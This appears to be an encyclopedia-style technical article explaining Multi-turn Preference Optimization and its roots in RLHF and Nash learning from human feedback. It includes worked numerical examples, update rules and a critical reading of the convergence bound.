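# Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO): training language models on preferences between whole conversations

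## Learning from preferences between single replies

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) is an algorithm for training a language model on judgments of which of two complete conversations is better. Lior Shani, Aviv Rosenberg, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google published it in May 2024, in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year. It extends a method for single replies that Munos and others had devised to address a weakness in the standard way of training chatbots on human judgments.

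### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that grades the action, and shifts towards actions with better grades. Nobody can write down a grading rule for most of what people want from a chatbot, but people can say which of two replies they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the grades from these comparisons.

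A policy $\pi$ is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible reply $y$ to a prompt a probability. Training starts from the reference policy $\mu$, a fixed model that can already hold a conversation. For a given prompt, $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$. A preference model is any function that returns this probability.

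Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual recipe. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a human rater preferred. They then assume that every reply has a hidden score $r(y)$, and that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

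This is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same idea as chess ratings. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores 0.85 higher than the other has about a 70% chance. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give scores that make the raters' recorded choices most likely.

In the last step the policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

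$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The regularization coefficient $\alpha$ sets its weight. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of reply, and its scores are unreliable for replies very different from those. Optimisation readily finds text that scores well without being good. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's probability under $\mu$ by $e^{r(y)/\alpha}$ and rescales so that the total is one. When $\alpha$ is small, the policy therefore depends almost entirely on the scores.

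### What a single score cannot express

Suppose people compare three replies to one prompt and prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. The model also rules out some preferences that don't form a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each, the gaps between their scores add up, so the model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time and cannot fit a true figure of 75%.

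Preference datasets pool judgments from many people, and the pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person ranks the replies consistently. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a case with three people. If one ranks the replies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

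Training still produces scores, but they depend on how often each reply appears in the comparisons. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward reproduces each reply's average win rate against the policy that supplied the data. Suppose that policy writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. Counting a reply against itself as a half, the average win rates in the 70% cycle are 0.64 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.36 for C. A has the highest average because its opponent is usually B, which it beats 70% of the time. The fitted reward therefore ranks A first and implies that A beats C about 76% of the time, although the true rate is 30%. This error barely worsens the fit, since A meets C in only 2% of the comparisons.

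RLHF then trains a policy using that ranking. With the same 80/10/10 policy as the reference and $\alpha$ set to 0.1, the trained policy answers A about 98% of the time, even though people prefer C to A 70% of the time. If the data policy had favoured C instead of B, the fitted reward would have ranked B highest, even with the same human preferences.

Even if strong cycles are rare and the reward model is only slightly wrong, maximising a score and winning comparisons are different goals whenever something restricts the policy. Munos and colleagues show this with a second example, in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Three replies have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint forces the policy to write the first reply twice as often as the second. Mixing those two gives the highest average score, but a policy that always writes the third reply beats the mixture in 50 comparisons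 out of 99. A KL penalty also restricts the policy, though softly.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues, then mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed fitting a preference model directly instead of using scores. The model is a network that takes the prompt and two replies and returns the probability that the first reply is better. It can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data, the learned model would also be the same whichever policy generated the pairs, but with finite data it will still be inaccurate on pairs it has rarely seen.

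Without scores there is nothing to maximise in the ordinary sense, so the aim has to change. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a reply from $\pi$ beats a reply from $\pi'$. The objective is

$$\pi^\star = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In other words, the goal is to find the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. This is a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to produce the preferred reply. Because the game treats both players alike, it has an equilibrium in which they choose the same policy, called the Nash policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues considered this idea first.

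In the A/B/C example, the Nash policy plays each reply one third of the time. Any single reply is then compared equally often with itself, a reply it beats and a reply it loses to, so it wins exactly 50% of the time. This holds regardless of which policy supplied the data. Munos and colleagues consider this spread an advantage because it gives weight to replies that different groups of people favour, whereas RLHF would settle on one. Readers may disagree with this judgment about fairness, since guaranteeing that no rival wins a majority of comparisons is weaker than giving each person the reply they wanted.

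In practice the penalty for leaving the reference policy returns. Munos and colleagues define the regularized preference (they write $\tau$ for the coefficient $\alpha$):

$$P_\alpha(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\mu)$$

Each player receives a penalty for its own distance from $\mu$. This game has exactly one Nash policy, but it depends on the reference. With the 80/10/10 reference and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the Nash policy plays A about 34% of the time, B 58% and C 8%. Always answering A would still beat this policy in about 60% of plain comparisons, but the penalty for moving so far from $\mu$ outweighs the gain.

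The algorithm that finds this policy, Nash-MD, is based on mirror descent, an update that raises the probability of better actions exponentially while penalising distance from the current policy. Standard mirror descent updates can circle the equilibrium without settling when used in self-play, where the policy's replies compete with other replies from the same policy. As A becomes common, C becomes attractive, then B, then A again. Often only the average of all past policies converges, and storing or sampling from many past language models takes a lot of memory and compute.

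Nash-MD instead pulls the opponent back towards the reference. At step $t$, with learning rate $\eta_t$, it forms a mixture policy, a normalised geometric average of the current policy and the reference:

$$\pi_t^{\alpha}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\,1-\eta_t\alpha}\;\mu(y)^{\,\eta_t\alpha}$$

The new policy then maximises preference against this mixture, less its distance from it:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\eta_t\,P(\pi \succ \pi_t^{\alpha}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t^{\alpha})\Big]$$

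which works out to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\alpha}(y)\;e^{\,\eta_t P(y\,\succ\,\pi_t^{\alpha})}$$

The example starts at the reference, where the mixture is $\mu$ itself, with a learning rate of 1. The win rates of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.36 for A, B and C go into the exponent, and one step raises A from 10% to 11.5%, leaves B close to 80%, and cuts C to 8.7%. This step resembles RLHF, but the method then recomputes the win rates, and every point of probability that moves from B to A raises the win rate of C.

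Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself converges when policies are small enough to store as a table of probabilities and the preference model is exact. After $T$ steps with a suitably shrinking learning rate, its KL divergence from the regularized Nash policy is at most $8/(\alpha^2(T+1))$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps, and halving $\alpha$ quadruples the number of steps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, that a different algorithm converges to the original, unpenalised equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every reply a positive probability, as in the A/B/C cycle.

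In their main experiment of 2023, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a version of Nash-MD in which they set the weight of the reference in the mixture by hand. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the summaries. With a weight of 0.125, the Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play, which sets the weight to zero, produced a model that beat the RLHF model 48.9% of the time. Training against the fixed reference alone produced a model that beat that reference 94% of the time but the RLHF model only 15% of the time, which suggests that a model trained against an opponent that never improves may do poorly against others. They did not tune the methods carefully, and the RLHF model learned from a different kind of judge. They offered the numbers as an illustration and did not claim that one approach is superior.

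In 2026, researchers are actively studying Nash learning alongside the standard methods. Zeng and colleagues say its drawback is that it requires a harder max-min optimisation. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, approximate the Nash policy over a batch of sampled replies without retraining the model. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented a later variant, Direct Nash Optimization, and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, though the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical procedure.

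### Why judge the finished conversation

The methods so far deal with one prompt and one reply. A conversation has several turns, each a complete reply by the model, and between turns the user writes a message that the model does not control. An easy way to extend the methods to conversations is to treat each turn as a separate single-reply problem. Raters read a conversation up to some point and say which of two candidate replies they prefer, which is called a turn-level preference. RLHF or Nash-MD then runs as before.

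Shani and colleagues argue against this. Their main example is a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a query well. Asking a clarifying question may be better than guessing, but raters usually want a direct answer, and the question looks unhelpful by comparison. Suppose a guess would be right four times in ten, and asking one question would let the chatbot answer correctly nine times in ten on its next turn. A rater who sees only the two candidate replies can't judge them properly without knowing how the user responds to the question and what the chatbot then does with the response.

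How good a reply is depends on what the model does in later turns, and training changes that. A clarifying question wastes the user's time if the model ignores the answer, but is useful once the model has learned to use the answer. A turn-level label can be right for one version of the model and wrong for the next, which is a worse problem than missing information. Shani and colleagues warn of "destructive biases" from preferences over intermediate actions. They also describe a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a sound strategy for a better sale.

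The alternative is a conversation-level preference, in which a rater compares two finished conversations that began from the same prompt. Often only the whole conversation shows whether it reached its goal, so the rater can judge the outcome instead of predicting it. The preference can also reflect good early decisions, because the two conversations may have diverged at the first turn, while two candidate replies at one point share all the history before them.

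The case for conversation-level feedback is strongest when the benefits of early replies appear only later. It is weaker for a string of unrelated questions, where each reply stands more or less alone and a turn-level label is both accurate and more informative. Conversation-level feedback also doesn't show which turns made the difference, because a rater's single choice covers every turn of both conversations, and a rater can prefer a conversation despite a bad reply in it. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile is partly an empirical question, which Shani and colleagues tested against turn-level baselines, but any method that accepts it must first work out how much each reply contributed to the rater's choice.

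## How MTPO scores each turn and updates the model

A rater chooses once between two finished conversations, and MTPO has to derive a score for every reply from that choice. It uses the Q-function, a standard reinforcement learning tool that gives the average outcome after a particular action. In Shani and colleagues' version, the outcome is the chance of winning a comparison.

### The conversation game

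A conversation starts with a prompt and lasts $H$ turns. At turn $h$, the model receives the whole conversation so far, $x_h$, and writes a reply, $y_h$. The user then responds, and adding both messages to $x_h$ gives $x_{h+1}$. MTPO models the user's response as a random draw, with probabilities that depend on $x_h$ and $y_h$ and stay the same throughout training. The finished conversation is $x_{H+1}$.

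A software tool can take the user's place. Each reply is then either a call to the tool or a message to the user, and $x_h$ holds the original request and a summary of the results so far. An action can also be a single token, one of the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. In that case, nothing happens between actions except that the token is added to the text. This gives a token-by-token version of the single-reply problem, which Nash-MD treats as one choice of a whole reply. In what follows, an action is a complete reply.

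To get feedback, the algorithm runs two conversations from the same prompt and obtains a preference between them. The two players in this game never talk to each other. Each holds its own conversation with the user, and they meet only when the preference model compares the results. Write $P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi')$ for the average probability that a finished conversation beats one that policy $\pi'$ produces from the same prompt. Averaging this over the conversations of a policy $\pi$ gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The regularized game has the same form as before:

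$$P_\alpha(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\mu)$$

The KL divergence now compares probabilities of whole conversations, including the user's messages. Both policies face the same user, however, so the user's probabilities cancel in the ratio, which leaves a sum over the model's own turns:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_h]\Big]$$

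Here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)[x_h]$ compares the two policies' probabilities for the next reply only. The penalty adds up over the turns, but the preference can never exceed 1, which limits how far the Nash policy can move from $\mu$. The Nash policy must score at least one half against $\mu$ after subtracting its penalty, so its total divergence is at most $1/(2\alpha)$, however long the conversation is. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the total over all turns is at most 5.

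### The preference-based Q-function

The Q-function takes a point in the conversation and a possible reply. It averages over everything that could happen next if the model gave that reply and then continued with policy $\pi$:

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(x_{H+1}\succ\pi')-\alpha\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_{h'}]\;\Big|\;x_h,y_h\Big]$$

The first term is the expected final preference against the opponent $\pi'$, and the second is a penalty for the present turn and all later ones. The present turn's penalty is the same for every candidate reply, so it doesn't affect which reply scores higher. Later penalties can, because different replies lead to different continuations.

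The scores can also be computed backwards. The value $V$ of a finished conversation is its chance of beating the opponent. The value of an earlier point is the average Q over the policy's possible replies there, and the Q of a reply is the average value of the points that the user's response could lead to, less the charge for the present turn:

$$V(x_h)=\mathbb{E}_{y_h\sim\pi}\,Q(x_h,y_h),\qquad Q(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\,[V(x_{h+1})]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_h]$$

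Suppose a chatbot can either answer a query at once or ask a clarifying question first. The reference policy $\mu$ assigns probability 0.5 to each. Answering leads to a finished conversation $a$. Asking leads to a good conversation $g$ with probability 0.8 and a bad one $b$ with probability 0.2, depending on the user's response. People prefer $g$ to $a$ 90% of the time, $b$ to $a$ 20% of the time, and $g$ to $b$ 95% of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes the model has no real choice after the first turn.

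Training starts with $\pi = \mu$, so the KL terms are zero and the opponent is $\mu$ as well. The opponent produces $g$ 40% of the time, $b$ 10% and $a$ 50%. Counting a conversation against an identical one as a half, the win rates are:

| Finished conversation | Calculation | Chance of beating $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.745 |
| $b$ | 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.170 |
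| $a$ | 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.370 |

The Q of asking is a weighted average over the user's possible responses, $0.8 \times 0.745 + 0.2 \times 0.170 = 0.63$. This is 0.26 higher than the Q of answering, which is 0.37, even though no rater compared the question with the direct answer as isolated replies.

### Why the opponent starts again from the prompt

In the definition of Q, the policy continues from $x_h$, but the opponent starts a new conversation from the prompt. Shani and colleagues restart the opponent this way because a good reply has to lead to conversations that beat all the alternatives, including those that never pass through $x_h$. They acknowledge that this may look peculiar. A more obvious design would start both players at $x_h$ and compare how they finish.

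Which reply looks better can depend on where the opponent starts. Suppose the chatbot has asked a question, the user has responded, and the chatbot can now give a detailed reply or a short one. People prefer the conversation with the detailed reply 60% of the time. Against a conversation in which the chatbot answered at once, the short reply wins 90% of the time and the detailed reply 60%, perhaps because a question followed by a long reply is tedious. If both players start after the question and the opponent picks either reply with equal probability, the detailed reply wins 55% of comparisons and the short one 45%. If the opponent instead starts from the prompt, answers at once half the time, and otherwise asks the question and picks either reply with equal probability, the detailed reply wins 57.5% and the short one 67.5%. This reversal could not happen under the Bradley–Terry model, where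 the finished conversation with the higher score does better against every opponent.

The backward calculation also depends on the restart. If self-play measured the value of each point against an opponent at the same point, every value would be one half by symmetry, apart from KL penalties. In the ask-or-answer example, the point after a helpful response would be worth no more than the point after an unhelpful one, so we couldn't use those values to tell whether asking the question was a good idea. Against an opponent that starts from the prompt, the values are 0.745 and 0.17.

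In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) instead assume a preference at every turn, not only at the end, and argue that this helps the model learn which steps were right or wrong. Their Q-function depends on where both players are in their conversations. In the theoretical version, they average over the points the opponent could have reached from the same prompt, so the comparison still includes other paths. That average is hard to estimate, so in practice they sample both players' replies from the same point.

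They also tested looking ahead in their own method. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, scoring a reply by the whole remaining conversation gave slightly better results than judging the current turn alone in the first two rounds of training, but the win rates were similar by the third. Looking ahead may therefore not always be worthwhile, at least when every turn has its own preference. MTPO doesn't have these turn-level preferences.

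### The update

During one update, the opponent is fixed at the current policy $\pi_t$, so the chance of beating it, $P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi_t)$, works like an ordinary reward for the finished conversation. After the update, the opponent is the new policy, so the same conversation can have a different reward.

Even with the opponent fixed, choosing probabilities for every possible conversation at once would be a huge problem. Shani and colleagues avoid it with an identity for two policies that face the same opponent. The difference between their regularized preferences is a sum of differences at individual turns, each measured with the Q-function and the KL penalties. MTPO can therefore solve a small problem separately at each point $x_h$. Writing $Q_t$ for $Q_\alpha^{\pi_t,\pi_t}$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the problem is

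$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\,|\,x_h)=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\eta\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,Q_t(x_h,y)-\alpha\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_h]-(1-\alpha\eta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)[x_h]$$

The new policy should put probability on replies with a high Q, while staying near both the reference and the current policy. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h\,|\,x_h)\;\propto\;\mu(y_h\,|\,x_h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y_h\,|\,x_h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\,\eta Q_t(x_h,y_h)}$$

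The exponential makes replies with higher scores more likely. If one reply's Q is 0.26 higher than another's and $\eta$ is 1, this factor multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{0.26}$, or about 1.30. Only differences in Q matter, because the final rescaling cancels any amount added to every reply's Q.

The factor $\pi_t^{1-\alpha\eta}$ preserves most of what the model has already learned. The factor $\mu^{\alpha\eta}$ pulls the model toward the reference policy. At each step, it slightly raises the probability of any reply that training has made much less likely than it was under $\mu$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the current policy has a weight of 90% in this average and the reference policy has 10%.

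In the example, training starts with $\pi_1 = \mu$, so the first two factors are equal for both replies and only the exponential matters:

$$\pi_2(\text{ask})=\frac{e^{0.63}}{e^{0.63}+e^{0.37}}\approx 0.565$$

For the second update, MTPO recomputes the scores because the opponent now asks 56.5% of the time. Both scores fall, since a player that asks more often is harder to beat, but the gap between them remains 0.26. Asking beats answering in $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$ of comparisons, which is 0.26 more than one half. With only two options, the gap doesn't depend on how often the opponent asks. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the second update raises the old odds to the power 0.9 and multiplies the result by 1.30 again, which brings the probability of asking to 0.621. The probability is about 0.845 after ten updates and 0.908 after twenty.

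The process stops when an update leaves the policy unchanged. Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t = \pi^\star$ in the update rule gives

$$\pi^\star(y_h\,|\,x_h)\;\propto\;\mu(y_h\,|\,x_h)\;e^{\,Q_\alpha^{\pi^\star,\pi^\star}(x_h,y_h)/\alpha}$$

In the example, the odds of asking are $e^{0.26/0.1} = e^{2.6}$, or about 13.5 to 1, so the probability of asking is about 0.931. A policy that always asked would win about 51.8% of plain comparisons with this one, but its KL penalty would be 0.025 higher, which is more than the 0.018 it gains in win rate.

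The formula resembles the RLHF solution, in which the policy is proportional to $\mu\,e^{r/\alpha}$, but here $\pi^\star$ appears on both sides because the scores depend on the policy they define. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived the same condition for single replies in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They started from a different method, which samples pairs of replies from the current policy, has a preference model pick the better reply in each pair, and trains directly on the labelled pairs.

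Because MTPO recomputes Q with the current policy, the score of an early reply changes as the model's later replies improve. Suppose that the outcome after the question depends on how well the model uses the user's response, and that the untrained model reaches the good conversation only 40% of the time. Asking then scores 0.02 less than answering, and the first updates make the model ask slightly less often. Once better later replies raise that rate to 80%, asking leads by 0.26 again. Until then, the pull towards $\mu$ limits the decline. With a deficit of 0.02 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the probability of asking would never fall below about 45%.

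A drawback of the same pull is that a reply with zero probability under $\mu$ keeps zero probability forever, because the update only multiplies factors together. A very rare reply can become common, but an algorithm that learns from samples must first sample it. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a method that approximates this update for single replies, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with $1/\alpha$ in bad cases. They added deliberate exploration to avoid this. Their result does not cover conversations, but MTPO also learns from samples of its own policy, and a useful conversation strategy may need several unlikely replies in a row.

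### MTPO-τ and its link to Nash-MD

Shani and colleagues built a variant of MTPO on the mixture policy of Nash-MD and called it MTPO-τ. Here τ is the weight of the reference in the mixture, not the regularization coefficient. At each point of the conversation, the mixture $\pi_t^{\alpha}$ is the product of the first two factors of the MTPO update, rescaled, so plain MTPO already moves from it. MTPO-τ changes only the scores. It replaces $Q_\alpha^{\pi_t,\pi_t}$ with the Q-function of the mixture played against itself:

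$$\pi_{t+1}(y_h\,|\,x_h)\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\alpha}(y_h\,|\,x_h)\;e^{\,\eta\,Q_\alpha^{\pi_t^{\alpha},\pi_t^{\alpha}}(x_h,y_h)}$$

Here the mixture continues the conversation after the reply being evaluated and also generates the opposing conversation from the prompt.

With one turn there is nothing left to continue, and the Q-function reduces to

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi_t^{\alpha},\pi_t^{\alpha}}(y)=P(y\succ\pi_t^{\alpha})-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\|\,\mu)$$

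The KL term is the same for every reply, so it cancels in the rescaling. This leaves $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^{\alpha})}$, which is exactly Nash-MD. Nash-MD is therefore also a form of self-play in which the mixture plays against itself, even though it looks like a contest between the current policy and a different opponent. Plain MTPO with one turn is the more traditional form of mirror descent, which Munos and colleagues had compared with Nash-MD. It moves from the same mixture but plays against $\pi_t$.

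In the ask-or-answer example, the two variants take identical steps because asking leads by 0.26 against every opponent. They can differ when the best reply depends on the opponent, as it does in a preference cycle. MTPO-τ is also harder to run, because it has to generate conversations from the mixture, and a language model can't average the probabilities of all possible replies exactly. Munos and colleagues approximated the mixture by averaging the two models' raw scores for each next token. Plain MTPO avoids the problem by sampling only from the current policy.

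### Multi-turn RLHF

For comparison, Shani and colleagues also defined multi-turn RLHF, which uses the same optimisation with one replacement inside Q. They fit a Bradley–Terry reward $r$ to preferences between finished conversations, and use it instead of the chance of beating the current policy:

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\mathrm{RLHF}}(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r(x_{H+1})-\alpha\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_{h'}]\;\Big|\;x_h,y_h\Big]$$

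The reward in this formula stays fixed during training and reflects the policy that generated the preference data, and there is no opponent. Like MTPO, multi-turn RLHF learns from whole conversations and credits early replies for later benefits, so comparing the two isolates the effect of replacing a fixed reward with preferences judged against the current policy.

The two quantities are on different scales, which matters when choosing $\alpha$. In the example, with unlimited comparisons between conversations from $\mu$, the best-fitting rewards are about 2.16 for $g$, 0 for $a$ and −1.29 for $b$. Asking then has an average reward of about 1.47 and answering has 0, compared with a gap of 0.26 under MTPO. One update with $\eta = 1$ raises the probability of asking to about 0.81, compared with 0.565 under MTPO. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the final multi-turn RLHF policy asks practically every time,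 and $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.56 to match MTPO's 0.931. The same $\alpha$ therefore restrains multi-turn RLHF much less in this example, so a fair comparison requires tuning it separately for each method.

The methods can also favour different replies when the user's response is unpredictable, even if the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose the bad conversation were so disastrous that people almost never preferred it to the direct answer. Asking would still win about 72% of comparisons, so MTPO would favour it. But the reward for a disaster has no lower limit. If people chose the bad conversation over the direct answer in fewer than about 1 in 6,600 comparisons, the average reward for asking would fall below the reward for answering directly, and multi-turn RLHF would learn to answer directly. A reward model would need very many comparisons to learn such an extreme score.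 For a chatbot that gives medical advice, answering directly might well be right because it avoids the disaster, and a method that only counts wins would miss this.

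## What is proved, and how the training code differs

In the ask-or-answer example, MTPO settled near the Nash policy within a few dozen updates, but that example had only one real choice and no preference cycle. Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges in any conversation game with finitely many possible replies if every score is exact. Their training code only approximates the algorithm in the proof.

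### The convergence theorem

MTPO starts at $\pi_1 = \mu$ and uses a learning rate that shrinks over time, $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$. Let $\pi^\star$ be the regularized Nash policy, and let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives any turn. Then at every step $t$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_t)\;\le\;\frac{32H}{t+1}\,\max\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha^2},\;H^2\log^2\mu_{\min}\Big\}$$

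This is the form of the bound in the paper's appendix; the main text gives a looser constant. The divergence covers whole conversations, so if it reached zero, the two policies would produce each conversation with the same probability. Doubling the number of updates roughly halves the bound.

The guarantee is for $\pi_t$, the latest policy, and not for an average of past policies. This is called last-iterate convergence.

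MTPO-τ's bound is a quarter of MTPO's. Multi-turn RLHF has the same bound as MTPO if its rewards lie between 0 and 1. However, it converges to the policy that maximises its fixed reward minus the KL penalty.

### How the proof works

The proof tracks the distance from the Nash policy to the current one. This distance is a sum over turns, averaged over the conversations that the Nash policy would have. At each point $x_h$, a standard inequality for mirror descent limits the distance after an update:

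$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{t+1})[x_h]\;\le\;(1-\alpha\eta_t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t)[x_h]\;+\;2\eta_t^2M^2\;+\;\eta_t\,\Delta_t(x_h)$$

The first term is the old distance, shrunk by the pull towards the reference. The second is the error from taking a finite step, where $M$ is the largest possible size of $Q_t - \alpha\log(\pi_t/\mu)$, the quantity that drives the update. In the third, $\Delta_t(x_h)$ is how much better the current policy's replies score at this point than the Nash policy's, after subtracting each policy's KL penalty for the turn.

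That last term can be positive at a single turn, so a proof that treated each turn separately would fail. For example, a clarifying question scores lower than a direct answer as long as the current model can't use the user's response, even if the Nash policy would ask the question.

The identity that lets MTPO solve a separate problem at each turn also solves this difficulty. Added up over the Nash policy's conversations, the terms $\Delta_t$ equal

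$$P_\alpha(\pi_t\succ\pi_t)-P_\alpha(\pi^\star\succ\pi_t)$$

The first part is one half, because a policy ties with itself. The second is at least one half, because the Nash policy loses to nobody. The total is therefore never positive, and the proof can drop it. Writing $D_t$ for the distance over whole conversations, this leaves

$$D_{t+1}\;\le\;\frac{t}{t+2}\,D_t+\frac{8HM^2}{\alpha^2(t+2)^2}$$

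Applying this inequality repeatedly gives $D_t \le 8HM^2/(\alpha^2(t+1))$, and a bound on $M$ completes the theorem.

### Why there is exactly one Nash policy

For single replies, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives a short argument that the regularized game has only one equilibrium. The KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, meaning a blend of two different policies scores higher than the average of their two scores.

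Blending two policies is harder in conversations, because averaging their probabilities turn by turn produces a different mix of conversations than tossing a coin before each conversation to choose which policy to use. Suppose one policy asks a question 90% of the time and then always gives a detailed reply, while the other asks 10% of the time and then always gives a short one. The coin toss produces a question and a detailed reply 45% of the time, and a question and a short reply 5% of the time. Turn-by-turn averaging produces each of these 25% of the time.

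Shani and colleagues therefore weight each policy by its probability of reaching the point in question, $\rho(x)$. For a blend with weight $c$ on the first policy,

$$\pi_c(y\,|\,x)=\frac{c\,\rho_1(x)\,\pi_1(y\,|\,x)+(1-c)\,\rho_2(x)\,\pi_2(y\,|\,x)}{c\,\rho_1(x)+(1-c)\,\rho_2(x)}$$

After the question, this policy gives the detailed reply 90% of the time, which restores the 45% and 5%. Its win rate against any opponent is the average of the two policies' win rates, and its KL penalty is no higher than the average of theirs. These two properties are enough for a classical minimax theorem to apply, so an equilibrium exists.

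The proof that there is only one Nash policy uses MTPO itself. The convergence proof works for any Nash policy, so if there were two, the same sequence of policies would converge to both. The two must therefore be identical at every point that a conversation can reach.

### The bound at language-model scale

Shani and colleagues don't evaluate their bound for a language model, so the figures here are a separate calculation from their formula. Suppose a conversation has 10 turns, $\alpha = 0.01$, and the least likely turn has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. Then $\mu_{\min}$ is $10^{-200}$ and its logarithm is about −460. The second quantity in the maximum is about 21 million, far above $1/\alpha^2 = 10{,}000$, and the bound is about 6.8 billion divided by $t+1$.

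The experiments train for 50,000 steps, and after that many updates the bound is about 136,000. But the Nash policy is never further than $1/(2\alpha) = 50$ from the reference policy, where training starts, so the theorem's guarantee after 50,000 updates is weaker than what we knew before training. The bound falls to 50 only after about 136 million updates, which would take 43 years at the experiments' typical speed of one step every ten seconds.

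The bound is large mainly because of $\mu_{\min}$. Scores include the KL penalties of later turns, and a policy that always chose the least likely reply would have a penalty of $\log(1/\mu_{\min})$ at each one. Longer turns have smaller minimum probabilities, so doubling the number of tokens per turn quadruples the bound. Results for single replies avoid this because there are no later turns. The bound for Nash-MD has no minimum probability, and neither does one in *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), which uses the same shrinking learning rate. Even with $1/\alpha^2$ alone, the bound after 50,000 updates would be 64, which is still above 50.

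The theorem shows that the policy converges to the Nash policy, but it does not predict training time, and actual convergence can be much faster than the bound suggests. In the ask-or-answer example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the theorem's learning rates bring the probability of asking to 0.928 after ten updates, compared with 0.931 for the Nash policy. The true divergence is then about 0.00005, while the bound is about 267.

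### Earlier proofs for whole trajectories

Shani and colleagues write that MTPO "provides the first guarantees for multi-turn settings." They are comparing it with previous Nash methods for language models, which covered only single replies. As a broader claim, it is too strong, because two earlier papers had proved results about preferences between whole trajectories (sequences of actions and responses, such as conversations).

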